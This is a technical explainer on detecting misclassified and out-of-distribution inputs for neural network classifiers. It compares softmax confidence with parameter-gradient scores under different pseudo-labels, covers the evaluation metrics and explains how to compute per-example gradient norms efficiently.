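# Detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs from a neural network's parameter gradients

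## The detection problem and the confidence baseline

A neural network classifier assigns every input to one class from a fixed list, even if the input fits none of them. People who rely on the classifier therefore need a signal of when to distrust its answer. The usual signal is the probability the network assigns to its chosen class. Since 2018, a smaller line of research has looked for a signal in the network's parameter gradients, which measure how training would change the network's weights if the input came with a particular label.

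A network trained on handwritten digits might label a badly written 4, whose top nearly closes, as "9", and a capital B as "8". The 4 is *in-distribution* (ID), meaning it comes from the same source as the training data, and it is a *misclassified input* because the network could have output the correct label but didn't. The B is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, one from a source other than the training data, and none of the network's labels is correct for it.

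Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed two separate tasks: predict whether the classifier errs on a given test input, and predict whether the input comes from a different distribution. The answers can differ. The network misclassifies the bad 4, which isn't OOD. A typed 4 is OOD for a network trained only on handwriting, but the network may well classify it correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the general point that a good OOD detector will reject some correct answers. An OOD input is certain to be misclassified only if it belongs to a new class, like the B. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that researchers often justify OOD detectors by the need to catch a classifier's mistakes, then test them on an outlier label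 that doesn't depend on the classifier.

### From logits to confidence

Every layer of the network except the last serves to turn the image into a list of numbers, the *feature vector* $h$. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a list of biases $b$, which gives one number per class, the *logit*: $z = Wh + b$. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

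$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the bad 4 produces a logit of 5 for "9", 3 for "4" and 0 for the other eight digits. Softmax gives "9" a probability of 84% and "4" a probability of 11%. The largest probability, here 84%, is the network's *confidence* (papers often write MSP, for maximum softmax probability). The standard baseline for both detection tasks flags an input when the network's confidence falls below a threshold.

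*Entropy*, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is the other common baseline. It uses all the class probabilities, and is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of classes scales it to between 0 and 1, and the bad 4 then scores 0.27. In practice the two baselines behave much alike. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a closely related measure, the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, and its detection results correlated highly with those of confidence.

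A softmax confidence of 84% does not mean the network has an 84% chance of being right. The exponential in softmax grows quickly, so small changes in the logits can change the confidence a lot. For example, raising the logit for "9" from 5 to 7 raises the confidence from 84% to 97.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that got 1.69% of test images wrong. Its mean confidence was 86% on those wrong answers and 91% on random Gaussian noise.

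The baseline still works because thresholding depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, and misclassified or unfamiliar inputs tend to rank below correctly classified ones. It fails on inputs that the network labels wrongly with high confidence. If the network labels the B "8" with 99% confidence, any threshold high enough to reject it will also reject every correctly classified digit with lower confidence.

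### Measuring a detector

A small example shows how the three usual measures work. A classifier makes seven predictions, five correct and two wrong, and the detector flags them from lowest to highest confidence.

| Confidence | Prediction | Wrong among those flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | wrong | 1 of 1 |
| 60% | correct | 1 of 2 |
| 90% | correct | 1 of 3 |
| 93% | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| 95% | correct | 2 of 5 |
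| 97% | correct | 2 of 6 |
| 99% | correct | 2 of 7 |

*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Two wrong and five correct predictions make ten pairs. The wrong prediction at 55% lies below all five correct ones, so the detector orders those five pairs properly. The one at 93% lies below three correct predictions and above two. That makes eight pairs out of ten, an AUROC of 80%. A coin toss gets 50%. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the pair count.)

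*FPR95* is the share of bad inputs accepted when the threshold is set to let 95% of the good inputs pass, so lower is better. With only five correct predictions, all of them have to pass, which puts the threshold at 60%. The wrong prediction at 93% is then accepted too. That is one of the two bad inputs, so FPR95 is 50%. In OOD detection, the good inputs are the ID ones and the bad inputs are the OOD ones.

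*AUPR* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong inputs that the detector flags. In the table, precision is 100% when the detector reaches the first error and 50% when it reaches the second. The area is usually estimated by averaging these precisions, which gives 75%.

Suppose errors are rarer, with ten correct predictions at each confidence where the table has one. The detector still orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly, so AUROC stays at 80%, and FPR95 is also unchanged. But to reach the second error, the detector must now flag 22 inputs, 20 of them correct. Precision at that point drops to 9% and the AUPR to 55%, although the scores haven't changed. Random flagging would give an AUPR of roughly 29% in the small set and 4% in the large one.

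An AUPR therefore means little without the error rate, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report both. On MNIST, confidence detects errors with an AUROC of 97% and an AUPR of 48%, far above the 1.7% AUPR that random flagging would get. When correct predictions are the target instead, the same detector has an AUPR of 100%, compared with 98% for random flagging.

Many researchers prefer AUPR when errors are rare, and Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it for that reason. But McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPR is not a better measure for comparing models just because one class is rare, and that it can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where the target class is more common.

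### One score, two tasks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain why a detector can do well on one task and badly on the other by writing down the best possible rule for each. To avoid errors on ID inputs, one should accept a prediction when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of rejecting an input relative to the cost of an error. To keep out OOD inputs, one should accept when

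$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of ID inputs in the stream. Class probabilities settle the matter in the rule for errors, and they do not appear at all in the rule for OOD inputs.

Zhu and colleagues picture two classes as two bell curves on a line. Errors concentrate where the curves overlap and confidence is low, as with the bad 4, which lies between the 4s and the 9s. Some OOD inputs fall in the same region, so low confidence helps detect them too. Others lie beyond the outer edge of a curve, far from any training example, where the classifier is most confident. The B may be one of these, on the far side of the 8s.

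Scores designed for OOD detection can be worse than confidence at finding misclassified inputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhu and colleagues ranked one network's predictions by confidence and found its errors with an AUROC of 84.9%. Four OOD scores applied to the same network reached only 69.0% to 77.7%. Confidence can be less effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the 2018 experiments in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, by Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, confidence separated correctly classified digits from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 97.8%, but from handwritten letters with an AUROC of only 87.6%.

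Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment of the score will close this gap, because uncertainty about which label to give differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A photograph that shows several objects deserves an uncertain label even though it is ordinary training material, and scores built on the logits separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. OOD inputs also often get confident labels. Across 14 image models, with the threshold set to pass 95% of ID images, more than 60% of OOD images passed on average under confidence, entropy and two related scores. A language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another let through over 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

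The same problem occurs with handwritten digits. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) includes experiments on Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of images made by blending pairs of digits so that either label is reasonable. A classifier should give such an image a high-entropy prediction, but a detector that treats high entropy as a sign of unfamiliarity will reject the image as unfamiliar when it is actually ambiguous.

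Even so, confidence is hard to beat, and any gradient method has to be judged against it. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on both tasks at once, scoring how well they accepted correct ID predictions and rejected everything else by F1, which combines precision and recall. When the OOD images resembled the training classes, none of the more elaborate single scores had a higher F1 than confidence, on CIFAR-100 or on the much larger ImageNet. They propose replacing the single score with two thresholds, one on confidence and one on an OOD score. On CIFAR-100 that raised F1 from 57.0% to at most 59.2% when the OOD images were very different from the training data, and from 67.4% to at most 67.7% when they were similar, with thresholds picked on the test data itself. For finding misclassified inputs alone, *When Does Perturbation Consistency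 Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform the simple scores in earlier careful comparisons.

### Parameter gradients

Training requires a measure of how wrong an output is. The usual measure is the *cross-entropy loss*, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the label $y$. The bad 4 has a loss of 2.17 with the label "4" and 0.17 with the label "9".

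The *parameter gradient* is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to every weight and bias in the network. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. *Backpropagation* computes all the entries in a single backward sweep. The network first processes the input and stores each layer's activations. The sweep then starts at the logits, where the derivative of the loss is $p - y$, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this error signal by the feature vector $h$ gives the derivatives for the last layer's weights. Multiplying it by the weights passes the signal to the layer below, and the same two steps repeat down to the first layer. In training, an optimiser averages the gradients over a batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this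 many thousands of times.

The sweep can also continue past the first layer to the pixels, which gives an *input gradient*. Attribution methods use it to show which pixels influenced an output. ODIN, the OOD detector introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), uses it to shift each pixel slightly in the direction that raises confidence, because this tends to affect ID images more strongly. ODIN then runs the altered image through the network, divides the logits by a constant, and thresholds the softmax output as usual. Its score is therefore still a form of confidence, since the gradient is only used to alter the image. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) contrasts ODIN with its own method, GradNorm, which computes its score from the parameter gradient.

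Such scores are based on the idea that an input that would force a large change in the parameters may be one the network has not learned. Oberdiek and colleagues call the size of that change "re-learning-stress". For example, when the bad 4 carries its true label, the error signal is +0.84 at "9" and −0.89 at "4", a strong push to change the weights.

At test time, however, the true label is unknown, so the loss must use another label. Oberdiek and colleagues use the network's predicted class. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a label unlike any the network saw in training. The choice of label strongly affects the error signal. With the predicted class "9" in place of the true "4", the error signal for the same image is much smaller, at −0.16 and +0.11.

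## Choosing the label and the loss

A *pseudo-label* replaces the unknown true label in the loss. Researchers have used the predicted class, a uniform distribution over all classes, the model's own probabilities, and a label that marks every class as correct. The choice determines whether a large gradient suggests that a prediction is unreliable or reliable, as a few short formulas for the last layer show.

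### The last-layer gradient

Write the pseudo-label as a vector $t$ with one entry per class, where the entries sum to one. The cross-entropy loss is then $L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$, the loss equals

$$L = \log \sum_j \exp(z_j) - \sum_k t_k z_k .$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the derivative of the second sum is $t_k$. The error signal at each logit is therefore $p_k - t_k$. The weight $W_{ki}$ connects feature $h_i$ to logit $z_k$, so the chain rule gives

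$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ki}} = (p_k - t_k)\, h_i .$$

Every entry of the gradient is a product of one number from the output and one from the feature vector. Summing the absolute values gives an L1 norm that splits the same way:

$$\|\nabla_W L\|_1 = \|h\|_1 \sum_k |p_k - t_k| .$$

The L2 norm is also a product, of the L2 norms of $h$ and $p - t$. Below, "feature norm" means $\|h\|_1$ and "output factor" means the sum on the right. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the same formula covers the biases if $h$ includes a feature that always equals 1. The formulas here leave out the biases.

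A forward pass produces both $h$ and $p$, so a last-layer score needs no backpropagation. It also can't contain information beyond those two vectors.

### The predicted class

Oberdiek and colleagues used the predicted class $\hat y$, which makes $t$ equal to 1 at $\hat y$ and 0 elsewhere. The error signal at $\hat y$ has size $1 - p_{\hat y}$. The other entries are the remaining probabilities, which also add up to $1 - p_{\hat y}$. The norm is therefore

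$$2\,(1 - p_{\hat y})\,\|h\|_1 .$$

If all inputs had the same feature norm, this score would rank them exactly as confidence does.

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, used the same gradient for active learning, where the aim is to pick the unlabelled examples most worth labelling. They showed that for any single label $y$,

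$$\|\nabla_W L\|_2^2 = \Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + 1 - 2p_y\Big)\,\|h\|_2^2 .$$

This is smallest when $p_y$ is largest, so the predicted class gives the smallest last-layer gradient of any label. The score is therefore a lower bound on the gradient that the true label would produce. For the bad 4, the L1 output factor is 0.32 with the predicted label "9" and 1.77 with the true label "4". The score underestimates the true-label gradient only when the prediction is wrong, which is the case an error detector is supposed to catch.

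The usual argument for using the predicted class as the label is that training leaves a network near a minimum of its loss, where gradients are small. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) makes this argument for networks that locate objects in images. But training minimizes the average loss over the training set, and the gradients of individual examples can cancel out at that minimum without each being small. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Wang and Ji (2024) make the stronger claim that a sufficiently complex network with unlimited data near an input has an output gradient of zero there. They concede that such assumptions are hard to meet. Even with unlimited data, the result would fail for a digit that people label "4" half the time and "9" the other half. The best prediction is 50% for each,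 so $p - t$ is far from zero for either label. A large gradient can therefore come from an ambiguous input that is well represented in the training data.

### A uniform target

GradNorm sets every $t_k$ to $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The norm becomes

$$\|h\|_1 \sum_k \left|\tfrac{1}{C} - p_k\right| .$$

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* writes the loss as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution to the softmax output. This differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so the gradient is the same. Igoe and colleagues note that the output factor is twice the total variation distance between $p$ and the uniform distribution. It is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on one class.

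The gradient for a uniform target is the average of the gradients for all $C$ labels, and GradNorm takes the norm of that average. Taking the norm of each gradient first, then averaging, gives something quite different. Label $k$ contributes $2(1-p_k)\|h\|_1$, and since the probabilities sum to one, the average is

$$2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)\|h\|_1 .$$

The probabilities cancel, leaving only the feature norm. Igoe and colleagues tested this version, among others, on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using the other two datasets as OOD inputs. Its last-layer AUROC, which by the algebra is the AUROC of the feature norm alone, ranged from 60.6% to 99.5% depending on the pair of datasets.

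### The model's own probabilities

Igoe and colleagues proposed weighting each label by the probability the model gives it. Their score, ExGrad, is the expected gradient norm,

$$\sum_k p_k \,\|\nabla \log p_k\| .$$

In the last layer, label $k$ has an L1 norm of $2(1-p_k)\|h\|_1$, so the score is

$$\|h\|_1 \sum_k 2\,p_k(1-p_k) .$$

Each term $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the variance of a variable that equals 1 with probability $p_k$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is close to zero for a confident prediction and largest for a uniform one.

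With only two classes and a constant feature norm, all three scores rank inputs in the same order as confidence. If the confidence is $c$, the output factors are $2(1-c)$ for the predicted class, $2c-1$ for the uniform target and $4c(1-c)$ for the expected norm. The uniform-target factor rises steadily with $c$, and the other two fall. With more classes, the rankings can differ a little. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence and the same predicted-class factor of 1, but their expected-norm factors are 1 and 1.25, and their uniform-target factors are 0.67 and 0.33. By both of these scores, the second prediction is less certain.

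*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) differentiates the probability instead of its logarithm. Training data leaves some uncertainty about the right parameters $\theta$, and the method estimates how much the probability $p_c$ of a class $c$ would vary as a result. To first order, a small change $\Delta\theta$ changes $p_c$ by $g^\top \Delta\theta$, where $g = \nabla p_c$. The variance of $p_c$ is then $g^\top \Sigma\, g$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the parameters. If all parameters are independent and equally uncertain, this is the squared norm $\|g\|_2^2$ times a constant.

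Since $\nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k$, the expected norm is the sum of $\|\nabla p_k\|$ over all classes. For a single class, the gradients of $\log p_c$ and $p_c$ differ most when $p_c$ is low. At $p_c = 0.01$ and a feature norm of 3, the L1 norm is 5.94 for the gradient of $\log p_c$ and 0.06 for the gradient of $p_c$.

Grünefeld and colleagues use the squared gradient norm to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data, and $p_c(1-p_c)$ to measure *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from real ambiguity in the input. The last layer can do little to distinguish the two. In a classifier with two softmax outputs, its contribution to the epistemic measure is $2\,[p_c(1-p_c)]^2\,\|h\|_2^2$, which is the square of the aleatoric measure scaled by the size of the features. Any other difference between the measures has to come from earlier layers.

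### A worked example

The table gives the L1 norm of a three-class classifier's last-layer gradient for a confident prediction and an uncertain one, both with a feature norm of 3, and for the same confident prediction with a feature norm of 1.

| Pseudo-label | p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), feature norm 3 | p = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), feature norm 3 | p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), feature norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
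| Predicted class | 0.12 | 3.60 | 0.04 |
| Uniform target | 3.88 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| Expected norm | 0.24 | 3.93 | 0.08 |

A large value suggests a problem under the predicted class and the expected norm, but a familiar input under the uniform target, because the network's prediction is then far from uniform. The score distributions in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* show both directions on the same ImageNet network, and the uniform target separates ID from OOD images better.

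A claim that "OOD inputs have larger gradients" is therefore incomplete without the pseudo-label used to compute them. For example, *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites earlier work for the finding that gradient magnitudes tend to be higher for OOD inputs. In the same paragraph, it discusses GradNorm, which depends on the opposite tendency, but it doesn't specify the target in either case.

A mistake in the formula can also reverse the direction. Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, compute a score for every pixel of a street scene and read a large value as a sign of an unknown object, whether the label is the predicted class or the uniform target. An algebraic slip in their derivation makes the error signal $p_k(1-t_k)$ instead of $p_k - t_k$. This only halves the L1 norm for the predicted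 class, but for the uniform target the norm becomes $(1-1/C)\|h\|_1$, which doesn't depend on the prediction.

In their OOD comparisons, Maag and Riedlinger replaced the L1 norm with one that sums the square roots of the entries and squares the result. Applied to $p$, this gives 1.42 for the confident prediction in the table and 2.97 for the uncertain one. Their uniform score rises with uncertainty, which matches how they use it, but it is not the norm of the gradient for a uniform target, so their results for it provide little evidence about GradNorm.

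### How the feature norm helps or hurts

The last column of the table matters if OOD inputs tend to have smaller features. Suppose an unfamiliar input gets the confident prediction with a feature norm of 1. Under the predicted class, its score drops from 0.12 to 0.04, so it looks safer than a familiar input with the same prediction. Under the uniform target, its score drops from 3.88 to 1.29, so it looks more suspicious. Smaller features therefore make OOD inputs harder to detect with the predicted class or the expected norm, and easier to detect with the uniform target.

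This comparison keeps $p$ fixed, so the smaller feature vector must align better with the weights of the winning class. If $h$ only shrank to a third of its size, the logits would shrink too, and without biases the confidence would fall from 98% to 70%. The predicted-class score would rise to 0.61 and the uniform score would fall to 0.73, both of which would suggest an unfamiliar input. The two scores conflict for OOD inputs that have small features but still get confident predictions.

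Features do tend to be smaller for OOD images on ImageNet, where the feature norm alone had an average AUROC of 74.7% in the GradNorm paper. Igoe and colleagues measured the effect of the conflict on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. The output factor of the expected norm had an AUROC of 94.4% alone, and multiplying it by the feature norm lowered this to 91.9%. When they subtracted the sum of variances $p_k(1-p_k)$ from 1 before multiplying, so that both factors should be large for familiar inputs, the AUROC rose to 99.5%. The pattern reversed for a network trained on SVHN and tested against MNIST, where the expected norm reached 84.0%, its output factor alone 81.3%, and the realigned product only 63.7%.

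### An all-ones label

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, chose a label that no training example could have. They call it a *confounding label*, meaning a vector that contains either no 1s or at least two. In their experiments every entry is 1, as if the image belonged to all classes at once. Computing the gradient for this label takes one backward pass, whereas computing a gradient for each possible class takes $C$.

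They reason that if the image is familiar, the network already has the right features and only has to connect them to the strange label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

The loss also changes. Softmax makes the classes compete, so Lee and AlRegib use *binary cross-entropy*, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each logit passes through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and with an all-ones label the loss is

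$$L = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log \sigma(z_k) .$$

(The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign, which has no effect on the norm.) The derivative with respect to each logit has size $(1-\sigma(z_k))/C$, so the last-layer norm is

$$\|h\|_1 \cdot \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \big(1 - \sigma(z_k)\big) .$$

Adding the same constant to every logit changes this score because it changes every sigmoid. The softmax probabilities stay the same, since the constant cancels in the fraction. For example, the logits (4.58, 0, 0) give the confident prediction from the table, and with a feature norm of 3 the all-ones score is 1.01. Subtracting 4 from each logit raises the score to 2.32 and adding 4 lowers it to 0.04, while the confidence stays at 98%.

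So the all-ones label can use information that confidence discards. It gives a high score to an input whose logits are all low, even if one of them is well above the rest. This helps only if unfamiliar inputs do have lower logits, which is uncertain because training with softmax doesn't fix the logits' overall level. An all-zeros label, which also fits the definition of a confounding label, would have the opposite effect, because its derivatives have size $\sigma(z_k)/C$ and grow with the logits.

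Combining the all-ones label with the ordinary softmax loss would be a mistake. The entries of $t$ would then sum to $C$ instead of 1, and the error signal would be $C p_k - 1$, which is $C$ times the error signal for a uniform target. This is GradNorm up to a constant, with large values for confident predictions. Lee and AlRegib's loss is different from GradNorm's, so there is no contradiction in interpreting a large gradient differently for each. Igoe and colleagues describe Lee and AlRegib's loss as a cross-entropy with a uniform distribution, and contrast the two papers' opposite reasoning about what they treat as the same loss.

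### Beyond the last layer

For all the parameters of the network together, the gradient of the softmax loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top (p - t),$$

where $J$ is the *Jacobian*, a table with one row per logit and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that parameter. The pseudo-label affects only $p - t$, and $J$ depends only on the input and the network.

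In the columns for the last layer's weights, $J$ contains nothing but copies of $h$ and zeros, which is why the norm splits so neatly. One layer further down there is more. Suppose the features come from $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Va + c)$, where $a$ holds the activations of the layer below and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to $V_{ij}$ is

$$\big[W^\top (p-t)\big]_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[h_i > 0] \cdot a_j ,$$

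where the middle term is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. The norm again splits into two factors, and they now depend on the size of $a$, on which features are active, and on the weights of the competing classes. Maag and Riedlinger work out the corresponding chain rule for convolutional layers.

Gradients in earlier layers also depend on the class weights. Suppose two classes each have probability 0.5 and the pseudo-label is one of them, so the error signal is −0.5 for that class and +0.5 for the other. If their weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the signal passed down to the features is (−0.1, 0.3), with an L1 norm of 0.4. If the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the signal is (−1, 0), with a norm of 1, although the last-layer output factor is 1 in both cases. A gradient from an earlier layer can therefore distinguish confusion between two similar classes from confusion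 between two classes that the network normally keeps far apart.

*Deep Active Learning with Noise Stability* (2022) argues that the size of the features, which the last-layer gradient relies on, is a less meaningful sign of uncertainty than the size of the features' gradient with respect to the weights that produce them. This favours earlier layers in principle, because $J$ could be large for unfamiliar inputs in ways that don't show in $h$ or $p$, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will be. Gradients from earlier layers also contain much that is unrelated to familiarity, and only experiments can settle which effect is stronger.

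### Confident mistakes

Using the predicted class as the label is least effective when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose the network labels the capital B "8" with 99% confidence. The error signal for the label "8" then has an L1 norm of only 0.02, compared with 0.8 for a digit classified with 60% confidence. Since the whole gradient is $J^\top(p-t)$, it shrinks along with the error signal in every layer. The B's logits would have to be roughly forty times as sensitive to the parameters for it to get the same score as the uncertain digit.

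If the confident prediction in the table is wrong and the second class is correct, the gradient for the correct label has a norm of 5.94, but the predicted-class score is only 0.12. Small scores for confident predictions are useful in active learning because they steer selection away from examples the network is already sure about, which Ash and colleagues mention as a property of their method. However, an error detector that uses this score will tend to miss confident errors, as will one that uses confidence.

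The other softmax pseudo-labels also have trouble with confident mistakes. When a prediction is confident, the expected norm is also close to zero, and the uniform target gives its highest output factor, which is read as a sign that nothing is wrong. All three can catch a confident mistake only if its feature norm or Jacobian is unusual. The all-ones label with binary cross-entropy depends less on confidence, but it will also miss a mistake if the logits are high.

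### Averaging before taking the norm

The expected norm averages the sizes of the gradients. If one averages the gradients themselves over the model's own probabilities, the result is always zero:

$$\sum_k p_k \nabla \log p_k = \sum_k \nabla p_k = \nabla \sum_k p_k = \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so changing the parameters cannot alter their sum. The same result follows from the error signal $p - t$, which is zero when $t = p$. It holds for every input, layer and norm.

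Even so, Igoe and colleagues include the score in their comparison and report a mean AUROC of 72.5% with all parameters and 74.1% with the last layer. A score that is zero for every input would tie every pair and have an AUROC of 50%, so the reported values must come from rounding errors or from code that departs from the formula. Rounding errors could raise the AUROC above 50% because their size can depend on the size of the features and probabilities.

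It is easy to depart from the formula by letting the software differentiate the pseudo-label along with the prediction. If $t$ is a fixed copy of $p$, the gradient is zero. If $t$ can change with the parameters, the loss is the entropy $H$ of the prediction, whose derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$. This derivative is zero for a uniform prediction and approaches zero as the prediction becomes completely confident, so it is a poor measure of uncertainty. For the two predictions in the table, with a feature norm of 3, the gradient norms are 0.54 and 0.46. Swapping the two distributions in GradNorm's KL divergence causes the same problem, because the divergence from $p$ to the uniform distribution equals $\log C - H$.

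The zero average also weakens a theoretical argument for the expected norm. Wang and Ji consider a small random change $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters and measure how far the prediction moves, as the KL divergence between the old output and the new one. They show that the average divergence is at most

$$\sum_k p_k \,\|\nabla \log p_k\| \cdot \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\theta\| ,$$

which is the expected norm times a constant. To get there, they approximate the divergence to first order as $-\sum_k p_k \nabla \log p_k \cdot \Delta\theta$ and bound each term separately. But the terms add up to exactly zero. The bound is true and very loose, because the real change in the prediction shrinks with the square of $\|\Delta\theta\|$.

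Keeping the second-order term gives a tighter connection. If the changes are independent with variance $\sigma^2$ for each parameter, the average divergence is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_k p_k \,\|\nabla \log p_k\|_2^2 .$$

So it is the expected *squared* L2 norm that measures how much a prediction moves under small random changes to the parameters.

Wang and Ji's own score, REGrad, uses squared norms but weights each class by $\sqrt{p_k}$ instead of $p_k$, because they worry that the other classes' gradients will contribute too little when the top probability is high. In the last layer, however, the two unlikely classes already supply over 98% of the $p_k$-weighted sum for the confident prediction in the table, because their squared norms are thousands of times larger than that of the top class. The square root instead reduces the influence of confidence on the ranking, so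 differences in the features and the Jacobian matter more. At equal feature norm, the uncertain prediction scores 17 times as high as the confident one with weights $p_k$, but only 3 times as high with weights $\sqrt{p_k}$.

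## Choosing layers and norms, and computing them at acceptable cost

A gradient score needs a forward pass and, for any layer but the last, a backward pass. It never updates the network. The steps are:

1. Put the network in evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, and makes batch normalisation use fixed averages from training. In training mode, batch normalisation uses statistics of the current batch, so an input's score would depend on which other inputs happened to be in the batch.
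2. Run the input through the network and keep the activations that enter each layer of interest.
3. Choose the pseudo-label and compute the loss. If the label depends on the prediction, treat it as a constant.
4. Run the backward pass, keeping each input's gradient separate.
5. Reduce the gradient of each chosen layer to one or more numbers, such as its L1 norm, and discard the rest.

### One gradient per input

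Ordinary training code fails at step 4 because it adds up the gradients of all inputs in a batch, since training only needs the total. Suppose two inputs have the same features, with a feature norm of 3, and error signals of (−0.5, +0.5) and (+0.5, −0.5). Each input's last-layer gradient has an L1 norm of 3, but the two gradients add up to zero. Even when nothing cancels, you can't tell from the total how much each input contributed.

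One solution is to process inputs one at a time, but this is slow because hardware works best on many examples in parallel. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed that one pass over a batch is enough for fully connected layers. Let $a$ be the activations entering the layer and $\delta$ the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for one input is $\delta a^\top$, so

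$$\|\nabla_W L\|_2^2 = \sum_{k,i} \delta_k^2 a_i^2 = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i^2\Big) .$$

Backpropagation computes $\delta$ for each input before summing gradients over the batch, so the code only has to save it. The L1 norm splits in the same way, into $\|\delta\|_1\|a\|_1$. For example, if $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $\delta = (0.6, -0.8)$, the gradient has six entries, an L2 norm of $3 \times 1 = 3$ and an L1 norm of $5 \times 1.4 = 7$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, either norm can be computed from two sums over 1,000 numbers, without building a matrix with a million entries. L1 norms add across layers, as do squared L2 norms.

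The loss for the batch should be the sum of the individual losses. Many loss functions return the mean by default, which divides every gradient by the batch size. Inputs in a smaller final batch would then get larger scores.

### Shared weights

The product formula does not hold when a layer applies the same weights several times to one input. A convolutional layer does this at every image position, and a transformer does it at every token. With $T$ positions, the gradient is $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$, and the terms can cancel. If two positions have the same activations and opposite error signals, their terms sum to zero, although each has a positive norm.

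Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, extended Goodfellow's formula to this case:

$$\Big\|\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top\Big\|_2^2 = \sum_{t,u} (a_t \cdot a_u)(\delta_t \cdot \delta_u) .$$

The formula comes from work on differentially private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient so that no single example has too much influence on the model. The formula compares every position with every other, which takes two $T \times T$ tables for an input with $T$ positions.

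*Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Mao and Xu, 2022) applies the formula to convolutions by treating an image as a list of $T$ patches. If each patch has $D$ numbers and the layer has $p$ output channels, the gradient has $pD$ entries and the formula's two tables hold $2T^2$ numbers, so the formula saves memory only when $2T^2 < pD$. In the first layer of VGG-11, an image classifier, the tables would hold 5 billion numbers per image, or about 20 GB, while the gradient has only 1,728 entries. In each of the last two convolutional layers, the tables hold about 77,000 numbers and the gradient has over 2.3 million entries. Choosing the smaller option in each layer reduces the total to 3.4 million numbers per image, from 133 million when every gradient is formed.

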